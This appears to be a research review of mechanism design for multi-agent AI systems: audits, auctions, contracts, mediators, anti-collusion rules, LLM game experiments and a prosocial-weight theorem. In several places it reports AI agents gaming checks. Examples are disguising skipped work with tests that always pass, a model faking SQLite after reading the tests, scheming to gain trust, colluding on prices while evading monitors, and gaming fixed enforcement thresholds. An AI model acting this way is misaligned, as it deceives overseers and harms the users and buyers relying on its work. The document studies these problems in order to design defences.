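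Checks cost money, but raising a charge costs almost nothing, so the simplest version of the theory recommends rare checks and the largest possible charge. One obstacle is that an offender cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the company can take away only what an agent earned in that round. A quick worker can lose 8 if its partner is careful, so careful work is better if p is above 0.25. If its partner is also quick, it can lose only 4, and p must be above 0.5. With p at 0.4, careful work by both agents is therefore an equilibrium, even though checks are too rare to make careful work dominant. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each agent prefers careful work only if it expects the same from the other.

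*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a more general problem, in which many agents can claim more than they deserve and the principal chooses how often to check each kind of claim. A false claim earns the payment minus the probability of a check times the penalty. Agents with little to claim honestly are the most tempted to lie. Higher penalties and cheaper checks never leave the principal worse off, even if the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. But the paper assumes that a check always exposes a false claim, whereas an agent that games its specification tries to make its false claims pass the check.

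### When the agent can fake careful work

Suppose an agent can disguise quick work as careful work at a cost of g, for example by writing tests that always pass, and no check detects the disguise.

| What the agent does | Payoff beside a careful partner | Payoff beside a quick partner |
|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 6 | 2 |
| Works quickly and openly | 8 − p × t | 4 − p × t |
| Works quickly in disguise | 8 − g | 4 − g |

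The charge does not appear in the last row, so if g is below 2, disguised quick work is better than careful work, however large the charge. With g at 1 and a charge of 1,000, both agents disguise their work, and the company's records list them as careful coders. Each agent earns 3, so welfare is 6, compared with 8 when there was no charge.

Careful work is the best choice only if both the expected charge and the cost of disguise are above 2. Once the expected charge is above 2, raising it further has no effect, and the company does better to raise the cost of disguise, for instance by running tests that the agents can neither read nor edit. GPT-5 mini could fake the database program SQLite with little effort because it could read the tests first.

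A perfect disguise is an extreme case. If a check sees through the disguise with probability q, disguised work earns 8 − g − q × t beside a careful partner, and careful work is better if

t > (2 − g)/q

If g is 1 and q is 0.05, a charge above 20 is enough, provided the agent has that much to lose. Larger charges can therefore work against imperfect disguises, but they also give agents more reason to develop better ones. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not always best when offenders can spend resources to lower their chance of being caught. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) shows that tougher punishment can even increase offending, with price-fixing cartels as its example. Something similar could happen with coders if a disguise takes the same effort however many skipped tests it hides, because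 an agent that has already made one may as well skip all the tests.

### An auction in which honesty pays

A charge for quick work is useful only if the company knows which behaviour it wants. Sometimes it first needs information that only the agents have, such as which of them can do a task most cheaply. Suppose the task would cost agent A 4, agent B 6 and agent C 9. If the company asks the agents for their costs and pays whatever they report, each has a reason to exaggerate.

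The company can instead hold an auction in which the lowest bidder gets the task and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, A wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2.

No agent can do better by lying about its cost. A's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. If A bids below 6, it wins and is paid 6. If it bids above 6, it loses the task and the profit. B could win by bidding 3, but it would then receive 4 for work that costs it 6. In general, an agent wants to win when the lowest rival bid is above its own cost and to lose when it is below. An honest bid achieves this whatever the others do, so the auction is incentive compatible.

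If the winner were paid its own bid, A would try to bid just under B's cost of 6, which it doesn't know. If A guessed too high and bid 7, B would win the task and do it at a cost of 6, although A could have done it for 4.

This honesty costs the company money, since it pays 6 for a task that costs A only 4. The general version is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each agent's payment reflects how its presence affects everyone else. Without A, the task would have cost 6, so A receives 6. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that such payments generally do not balance, so someone outside the group has to cover the difference. Hao and colleagues list balanced payments as a common requirement alongside incentive compatibility, but designers often cannot have both along with everything else they want. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this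 in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. When a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no rules can guarantee honest reports, voluntary participation, balanced payments and every worthwhile trade together. Some failed deals between bargaining agents may therefore be unavoidable without outside money.

An agent also has to recognise that honesty is best. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model bid truthfully every time in an auction and another almost never bid exactly truthfully. Novikov describes a stricter standard, which requires the best move to be obvious at every step. A sealed second-price auction fails this standard, but an open version can meet it. The company could announce a price of 10 and lower it gradually, letting agents drop out until one remains. B leaves at 6, and A gets the task at that price, as before. An agent only has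 to stay in while the price is above its cost, and doing so can never lose it money.

#### Two bidders who collude

In this auction, an agent acting alone does best by bidding honestly, but two agents can do better by colluding. Suppose A and B agree that B will raise its bid to 10. A still wins, but the second-lowest bid is now C's 9, so A's profit rises from 2 to 5. A can pay B 1 and keep 4, while the company pays 9 instead of 6.

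B gains nothing by breaking this agreement, because it could win only by bidding below A's 4, at a loss. If the winner were paid its own bid, the agreement would be much less stable. A would have to bid close to 9 to profit from it, and B could then bid 8, win and earn 2, twice what A had promised. The payment rule that removes each agent's reason to lie therefore also removes B's reason to break the agreement. The company has to weigh the benefit of honest bids against the risk of stable collusion, and the choice may depend on whether the bidders can communicate.

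Novikov cites a result by Mikhail Goubko that a principal can design payments under which no coalition of agents gains by departing from the plan, if each agent's pay can depend on what all the agents do. This requires the principal to observe every agent's actions.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Agents can also change the game themselves, for example by signing a binding contract that moves payoff from one agent to another depending on what each does. If the two coders agree that an agent working quickly beside a careful partner must pay that partner 3, both earn 5 in that case instead of 8 and 2. Careful work is then dominant, and both have reason to sign because they will each earn 6 instead of 4. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove in *Get It in Writing* that with a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that does not rest on empty threats achieves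 the highest possible welfare. For this to hold, one agent must propose the contract, all must accept it, and it must be possible to identify who deviated. The payments must also be automatic, because agents can decline to make voluntary payments, which would leave the original equilibrium in place.

The agent that proposes the contract can keep all the benefit. In the coding game, the proposer could demand a signing fee of 2. It would then earn 8, while its partner would earn 4, the same as without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues show that welfare may fall short of the maximum when several agents can make proposals.

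A mediator is a program that acts for the agents that delegate to it. In *CoopEval* (2026), it chooses one action for all of them based on how many have delegated. For the coders, it could work carefully if both delegate and quickly if only one does. Two agents that delegate earn 6 each, while one that withdraws earns 4 at most, because the mediator then works quickly for its partner. This removes the need for charges, but only if agents cannot pretend to delegate and then act for themselves, a condition that *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes explicit. The coders would therefore have to hand over their access to the codebase. Punishing the agent that withdraws doesn't lower its partner's payoff here, since quick work is the best reply anyway. In other games, punishment can also hurt the agents that delegated. In an example from *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving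 Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), a mediator punishes one diner who didn't delegate by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, which makes their evening worse too.

Reputation extends the threat of retaliation to partners an agent hasn't met yet. Suppose rushing gains an agent 2 now, but the bad record costs it L in every later round. With δ as the probability of another round, the agent has reason to hold back if

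2 ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ)

If L is 1, δ must be at least 2/3. Novikov describes a similar limit on any agreement that no court enforces, where the promised reward cannot exceed the relationship's future value. The record must also be reasonably accurate and stay attached to the agent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers a marketplace where the only evidence about sellers is noisy, biased complaints. Agents can also abuse the complaints system, for instance by reporting an honest rival. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) found such abuse in simulations, and the most robust rule it tested combined evidence from several rounds and raised penalties step by step.

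### Hidden actions and hidden types

The company's difficulty in detecting quick work is an example of a problem economists have studied for decades. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply that research to systems in which a supervising agent, acting as the principal, divides a task among other agents. They argue that the theory applies whenever those agents know things the supervisor does not and have goals that differ from its own.

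The supervisor would struggle to watch everything, because each agent works with its own files and tool results, and a supervising model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent's written explanation may also not reflect how it reached its decision. The effort of following every step would also defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe after the work has begun. Rauba and colleagues use the example of a gold mine that yields either a $2,000 find or a $500 find, where hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the employer expects to make $1,000. If a $100 bonus for the larger find persuades the miner to work hard, the employer expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus. Hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33,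 so the bonus is enough only if the miner will make the extra effort for that amount.

The company could likewise charge its coders for broken software instead of quick work. Suppose careful work breaks the software 20% of the time and quick work 70%. Quick work then raises the expected charge by 0.5 × t, so t must be above 4 to deter it. But careful coders also pay the charge 20% of the time. If they are free to leave, the company has to compensate them for that risk with higher basic pay.

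Hidden type is a fact about the agent, such as how reliable it is, that the principal doesn't know when it assigns the work. One remedy is screening, which means offering options that lead different types to choose differently. Suppose reliable agents break the software 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. The company offers either a flat payment of 5, or 7 with a deduction of 10 for each break. A reliable agent would average 6 from the second offer, so it takes it. An unreliable agent would average 2, so it takes the flat payment. The company can then tell the two types apart by their choices, as long as the agents can judge their own reliability and choose based on the payment.

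Rauba and colleagues apply the same distinction to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal of its own. They classify misbehaving now and concealing it as hidden action, and behaving well to gain trust and exploit it later as hidden type. The latter is harder to screen for, because a scheming agent can gain trust by choosing whatever offer a trustworthy agent would.

They concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggest that releasing a model to the public is the closest equivalent. To the objection that models may not be rational maximisers, they reply that developers train and deploy them to optimise objectives. This defence is weak because models given the same payoffs and instructions in earlier experiments behaved very differently. The paper also reports no experiments. But its framework is useful even for agents without secret goals,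 because a support agent that closes unsolved tickets already has a different goal from its principal and knows more about the tickets than the principal does.

### What carries over from the fight against cartels

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) look for AI equivalents of five kinds of measures authorities use against human cartels. Their proposals are mostly untested.

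| Human measure | Example | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A €2.93 billion EU fine for truck makers | Lower an agent's score, remove its tools or exclude it | Its developer can relaunch it in a slightly different form |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first company to confess | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Agents may report falsely, or not know they are colluding |
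| Monitoring | Statistical checks on bids | Logs, overseer agents and random audits | Similar models may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids and help for new competitors | Hide or delay information about rivals, and mix models | The same restrictions can hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Independent observers and staff rotation | Outside audits, gradual release and a human off switch | There are too many interactions for people to review |

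Authorities offer leniency so that cartel members face a prisoner's dilemma and betray one another. In the truck case, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Suppose two colluding agents each face a penalty of 10 with a probability of 0.2. If the other stays silent, confessing saves an agent 2 on average but ends the cartel, so the agent gains only if future collusion is worth less than 2. If the other is about to confess, the agent does better by confessing first. A leniency rule therefore works best when the members already distrust each other.

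A reward for the first agent to report a cartel could go to the agent that started it. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 price agreement between vending machines, broke it and then reported Claude Opus 5, so it might have received such a reward. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards.

Sanctions depend on knowing whom to punish. Investigators can trace the decisions of people in a human cartel, but it is much harder to identify which part of a model's training led to a high price. A ban also has little effect if "Model A" can return as "Model A.1" after a tiny change. One answer to both problems is to make the company that deployed the agent pay for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that under strict liability, in which a party pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, the authorities need to know only the harm.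 They would not have to prove what the model intended. If several companies' agents raised prices together, however, someone would still have to divide the harm among the companies.

Monitoring runs into the same problem the company had with its coders. Agents that learn which patterns trigger a penalty may disguise their collusion by adding small random changes to their prices or taking turns being the cheapest, which costs them very little. Random audits make it harder for agents to collude only when no one is watching, but auditors still have to recognise the collusion.

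Market design avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require anyone to prove collusion. For example, the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future price increases. Hiding rivals' past prices from pricing agents is a similar measure, and it lowered prices in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, but the evidence for that is weaker because Lee's mixed markets were not reliably more competitive than uniform ones.

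Hiding information can prevent useful cooperation as well as collusion. Sellers that can't see their rivals' prices can't punish one that undercuts them, as the designer intends. But hiding two coders' past work from each other also stops them from retaliating against careless work, which gives them less reason to be careful. Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. The agents' behaviour may look the same in both cases, so a designer has to check whether an agreement harms anyone outside it before making it harder to keep.

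## Experiments that change the rules

A mechanism that works for perfectly rational agents may fail with language models, which sometimes misjudge or ignore payoffs. Several research teams have therefore changed the rules while keeping the models the same.

### Four mechanisms in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points, and the models play in every possible combination.

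Two of the games are a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The fourth is the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but each gains by going one lower than the other, and this reasoning leads down to 2.

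With no mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, and less in the public goods game. Models cooperated much more in GT-HarmBench's stories than in these games, which consist of bare numbers and come with an instruction to be selfish.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is above 50%. Under reputation, agents get new partners each round and see those partners' recent games. A fuller version also shows the records of those partners' earlier partners, which could help an agent tell whether a defection punished a cheat or exploited a cooperator.

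For mediation and contracts, the agents write the rules. Each agent proposes a plan for the mediator or a list of payments for each action. All the agents then vote, and the software picks one of the designs with the most approvals. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs. The software carries out the mediator's actions or the payments, whereas GT-HarmBench only described its contracts in the prompt.

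The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Fuller reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 27 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 15 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 9 | 85 | 114 |
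| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 28 | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 58 | 78 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 | 70 | 80 |

Contracts worked best on average, but they spread the gains unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.50 it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between repeats. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

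Mediation depends on a well-designed mediator and on agents delegating to it. A mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates gives the other an incentive to stay out and defect. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to delegate to the winning design. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out which action was best but then chose at random to remain unpredictable.

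Repeating the games recovered about 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the other two. In those two, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

Reputation was the weakest mechanism. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record at all, so building a good record brought them little benefit. Reputation worked even worse when agents saw more history. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler version of the mechanism, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the probability of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The models evidently did not weigh the future as the theory assumes, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

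#### When agents adapt

*CoopEval* tests whether cooperation would last by simulating a population that starts with equal numbers of each model. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more become more common, as if users kept switching to the most profitable agent. With no mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7 to 2 on the same scale. It rose to 99 with repetition and to about 100 with mediation and contracts. The researchers did not run this test for reputation.

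This is encouraging because competition between agents usually makes a social dilemma worse. In one population playing a public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from the second most profitable model to the second least profitable after the mix of other models changed.

But this simulation only selected among six fixed ways of playing, so no model learned anything, and none of the six was designed to exploit a contract or a mediator. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so a population that began with enough defectors might keep defecting.

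### A ban on collusion, with and without enforcement

The governed-market experiment in *Institutional AI* used Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms can both profit if each leaves one product to the other. It tested all six pairings of GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with itself, and ran each pairing 15 times under each of three regimes.

Under the first regime, the firms were told only to maximise long-run profit. The second regime added a fixed notice to the prompt, prohibiting the firms from coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production to raise prices. The notice warned that they might be monitored, but firms that ignored it faced no penalty.

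The third regime enforced public rules. A program with no language model in it checked the market figures for concentrated sales, specialised firms, simultaneous changes in output and outputs that stayed too similar. If the evidence persisted, a firm went from a warning to a fine and, in the worst cases, to a temporary suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. In every round, each firm read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to regain good standing.

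Fines of this size can outweigh the profit from collusion. In Lin and colleagues' main game, dividing the market earns each firm 1,800 per round, about 356 more than competing. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, so dividing the market earns less than competing if a firm expects to be fined in at least 57% of the rounds when it colludes. With a 100% fine, that threshold falls to 20%.

The researchers measured collusion by comparing concentration and specialisation with their levels in the competitive equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. The researchers combined the two comparisons into a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

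| Average over 90 runs | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion level, 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the collusion level by 1.28 compared with no governance and by 1.20 compared with the written ban. Both differences are more than 1.2 standard deviations, and statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. The level fell in all six pairings.

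The written ban made no reliable difference overall, and its effect varied by model. The average level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok 4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 mini. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction not to collude on prices. Each pairing had 15 runs, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

#### Why the ban did so little

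The researchers' explanation is that a fine removes the profit from collusion, while a written rule leaves it in place. A companion theory paper, also called *Institutional AI*, proposes that designers look for environments where compliance is the agents' best response, instead of prompts that make agents comply.

That can't be the whole explanation, because in the sales-quota test a one-line instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales without changing any payoff. But an invalid sale is easy to recognise, and market division may be harder to spot. The notice that banned market division also told each firm to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit. A firm that mostly makes the product it can make cheaply might reasonably think it is following that instruction, especially if it has never exchanged a message with its rival.

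The enforced regime changed the payoffs and also removed this ambiguity. Firms learned from its notices when their own conduct counted as a problem, and the notices included advice to diversify. Firms may have responded to that advice, the fines or both. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

The threat of fines alone was not enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. This looks more like repeated correction than deterrence. On average, the first sanction came around the fifth round.

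It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The program fines firms for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion scale measures the same two things, so a firm that learned to avoid fines would automatically score as less collusive. Profits fell, but partly because the fines were deducted from them.

Suppose both firms in Lin and colleagues' main game slowly cut all their outputs by 18%. Their market shares and the balance between their products would stay the same as under competition, so the scale would show no collusion. But the price would rise from about 63 to 70, and each firm would earn about 1,580 per round instead of 1,444. Nothing suggests that the agents did this, though *Institutional AI* warns that firms might learn to game its fixed thresholds.

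### Who pays to punish?

A program handled enforcement in that market at no cost to the firms. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves enforcement to the agents. Its simulation, SanctSim, puts seven copies of one model through 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the group's members share it equally. In one of the groups, members can then reward or punish one another, and each token they spend either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 away.

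If all seven agents are in the same group, each token in the pot returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. An agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens gains about 15.4 compared with contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token to punish that agent, it loses 18, so free-riding leaves it worse off than contributing. Each punisher gives up only one token but still has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

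The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Each agent earns 52 per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution | Joined the group with punishment | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
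| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

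Of the nine models, only the last five reason at length before answering. Every model used rewards more than punishments. People in the experiment that SanctSim copies used 1.66 punishments for every reward and contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

The most cooperative models hardly punished anyone, so it is hard to credit punishment for their cooperation. The threat of punishment may have led them to contribute, or they may have already been inclined to cooperate and preferred the group with more ways to support cooperation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the agents chose their own groups.

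Punishment can also cancel the gains from the cooperation it protects. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes a total of 4 tokens from the two agents involved. Without punishment, GPT-4o mini's contributions would have given each agent about 48.9 tokens per round. The agents earned 41.4, so punishment used up most of the gain from cooperating. Agents running o3-mini at its high setting earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

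#### Why some reasoning models free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed were more likely than cooperative agents to mention equilibrium strategies, the benefit of others' contributions and a wish to keep things simple. One o1-mini agent in the group without punishment argued that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because its group could not enforce cooperation. Agents could choose to join the group with punishment, but o1-mini did so only 28% of the time.

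This reasoning also failed to serve the agents' own interests. Free-riding works only while others contribute, and all seven agents were copies of the same model. As they reached the same conclusion, there was less and less to exploit. They averaged 39.8 tokens, while GPT-4o's agents averaged 48.1.

Factors other than reasoning also affect contributions, though. Contributions from o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as its reasoning setting went up, although the figures for the high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

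### Do newer models behave the same way?

The original experiments date from early 2025. In *CoopEval*, more recent models free-rode in a one-off public goods game whether or not they reasoned, so the gap between reasoning and ordinary models seems to have narrowed. The researchers suspect that developers now train even ordinary models on reasoning written by other models. But *CoopEval*'s agents were explicitly told to maximise their own points and SanctSim's were not, so the prompt could account for part of the change.

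Results differ on whether punishment increases cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that costly punishment did not increase cooperation in models of any size it tested. Agents that contributed more tended to be punished more. Among people, such punishment is often revenge by free-riders, but some of these models showed the pattern in the first round, before anyone had punished them. In one example from *Bias Cascade* (2026), however, contributions rose after the initial punishment and stayed higher without any more of it.

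Some models do not respond properly even to a simple change in payoffs. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this with twelve open models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should turn down any offer below 40.

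The only model trained to reason was also the only one to put its limit in the right place. Two others moved their limits part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear limit. In a different game, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf changed only the order of the two options.

Reasoning may therefore both harm and help cooperation, because an agent that works out that free-riding is profitable is also more likely to notice when new rules make it unprofitable. CoopEval's results partly fit this. GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated much without a mechanism, and it earned the least under both mediation and contracts. But Gemini did about equally well under those two mechanisms with its reasoning on or off.

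### Costs and loopholes

The experiments differ in what they change, who pays for enforcement, and how much opportunity the agents have to get around the rules.

| Experiment | What changes | Who pays for enforcement | Chance to find a way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation and contracts | The available actions or the payoffs | No agent, since software enforces the rules | Agents propose and vote on designs, then play once |
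| Written ban on collusion | Only the wording | Nobody, since there is no enforcement | Agents can simply ignore it |
| Enforced market rules | Payoffs and wording | Firms pay fines, but monitoring is free | Many rounds, but each run starts afresh |
| SanctSim | Payoffs, if members choose to punish | The agents that punish | Agents can switch groups every round |

The clearest successes come from experiments in which agents don't have to pay to enforce the rules. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason, but it is what we would expect from the second-order free-rider problem. In a real market, somebody would have to pay for the monitoring program and for deciding disputed cases, a cost the simulations leave out. The simulations also give the program accurate figures for every firm's output, which a regulator might struggle to get.

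Most of these tests provide little evidence about loopholes, because the agents could not probe the rules over time. In the collusion experiment, the researchers tried several versions of the fines and credits, dropped those that failed to prevent severe collusion, and tested the best ones on a second family of models. They then fixed the rules and collected new runs for the final results. The firms started each run with no memory of earlier ones, so only the researchers could learn from one run to the next. Outside the experiment, a company's pricing agent would keep its records, and the company could keep adjusting the agent's prompt until the fines stopped.

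Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, come closest to testing this. Their market has 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can produce only one of three goods and needs the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. An agent can accept a trade and keep the other side's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds, with up to 16 simple attackers added to the market. The rules included reputation scores, contracts, costly sanctions and a complaints system. Mediation, in which a neutral program carries out the trades, held up best.

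They then replaced the simple attackers with language models and tried six versions of the attackers' prompt to find the most damaging one. The best attack lowered the honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the market never collapsed. This is better evidence of robustness than a test against agents that simply accept the rules. However, it covers only mediation, and the measure was harm to honest traders. A self-interested agent might prefer a loophole that earns it a steady profit without drawing complaints.

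*Institutional AI* suggests also training models on the warnings and fines, so that agents might learn to compete with fewer sanctions. But the training would also reinforce any profitable behaviour the monitor misses, including an 18% cut in output that leaves every market share unchanged.

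## What the rules cannot specify

A rule can apply only to what somebody can observe and describe. Suppose the company with two agents on one codebase penalizes quick work enough that both agents work carefully and earn 6 each. Each agent also decides whether to document its code so the other can easily build on it. Documenting lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. But the company checks only tests and bugs, and the results are the same with or without documentation.

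| | B documents | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A documents** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **A doesn't** | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

An agent earns 1 more by skipping the documentation, whatever its partner does. Self-interested agents therefore both skip it and earn 6, although they could have earned 8. A higher charge for quick work wouldn't help, because neither agent is working quickly. They are in a new prisoner's dilemma over documentation, which the rules don't cover.

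Huang and colleagues argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that such gaps are unavoidable in realistic settings, and that developers should therefore build agents that value other agents' payoffs as well as their own.

### A weight on everyone's payoff

Their prosocial agent maximises

own payoff + λ × welfare

The prosocial weight λ is zero for a purely self-interested agent. Documenting lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises welfare by 2, so the agent documents if 2λ > 1, or λ > 0.5. Welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so at λ = 0.5 the agent values its partner's payoff a third as much as its own (0.5 compared with 1.5).

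This result did not require a rule about documentation, and the prosocial weight also applies to cases that a rule's author would not have thought of. An agent with λ = 0.5 would warn its partner about a risky change, or fix a bug outside its own task, whenever the partner gained more than three times what the agent lost.

Huang and colleagues prove that if λ is high enough, the outcome with the highest welfare becomes an equilibrium. If that outcome was already an equilibrium among self-interested agents, it remains one at any λ. In a dilemma where each agent always does better by defecting, every agent earns more when all are prosocial, just as both coders here would earn 8 instead of 6.

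### The theorem

The theorem covers rules of any kind, including fines, bonuses, restrictions and recommendations. Let ω stand for the situation the agents are in. The rules sort situations into groups and treat all the situations in a group alike. For a set of rules M, let A\*(ω) be the combinations of actions with the highest welfare, and let NE(M, ω) be the Nash equilibria among self-interested agents. The assumption is that, whatever rules the designer chooses, there is a positive probability of a situation where

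A\*(ω) ∩ NE(M, ω) = ∅

In words, none of the best combinations of actions is an equilibrium. Now let W\*(ω) be the highest possible welfare and W(M, ω) the welfare in the best equilibrium. The theorem states that the expected loss is positive:

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W(M, ω)] > 0

The proof first shows that in the situations the assumption describes, even the best equilibrium has less than the highest possible welfare. In every other situation, an equilibrium can at most match that maximum, so nothing offsets the loss.

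Huang and colleagues also give a minimum for the loss, which is the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest welfare loss from any inefficient combination of actions. The documentation example has only one situation, so the minimum is simply the smallest such loss, which is 2 (when only one agent documents). The actual loss is 4, because neither agent documents.

### How much the assumption already contains

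The theorem's conclusion, that self-interested agents will sometimes miss the best outcome, follows almost directly from its assumption that no available rules can make that outcome stable in every situation. How often this assumption holds is an open question.

Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which rules fail to deter defection, both based on older economics. Under the first, the evidence available to the rules is the same whether or not an agent defects, so any payment is also the same and can't offset the temptation to defect. This is the coders' problem with documentation. Under the second, defection is detectable, but the rules can't take away as much as the agent gains from it.

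Being unable to tell situations apart doesn't cause a loss by itself. For example, the company didn't need to know how much an agent gained from quick work, as long as the charge equalled the harm to the partner.

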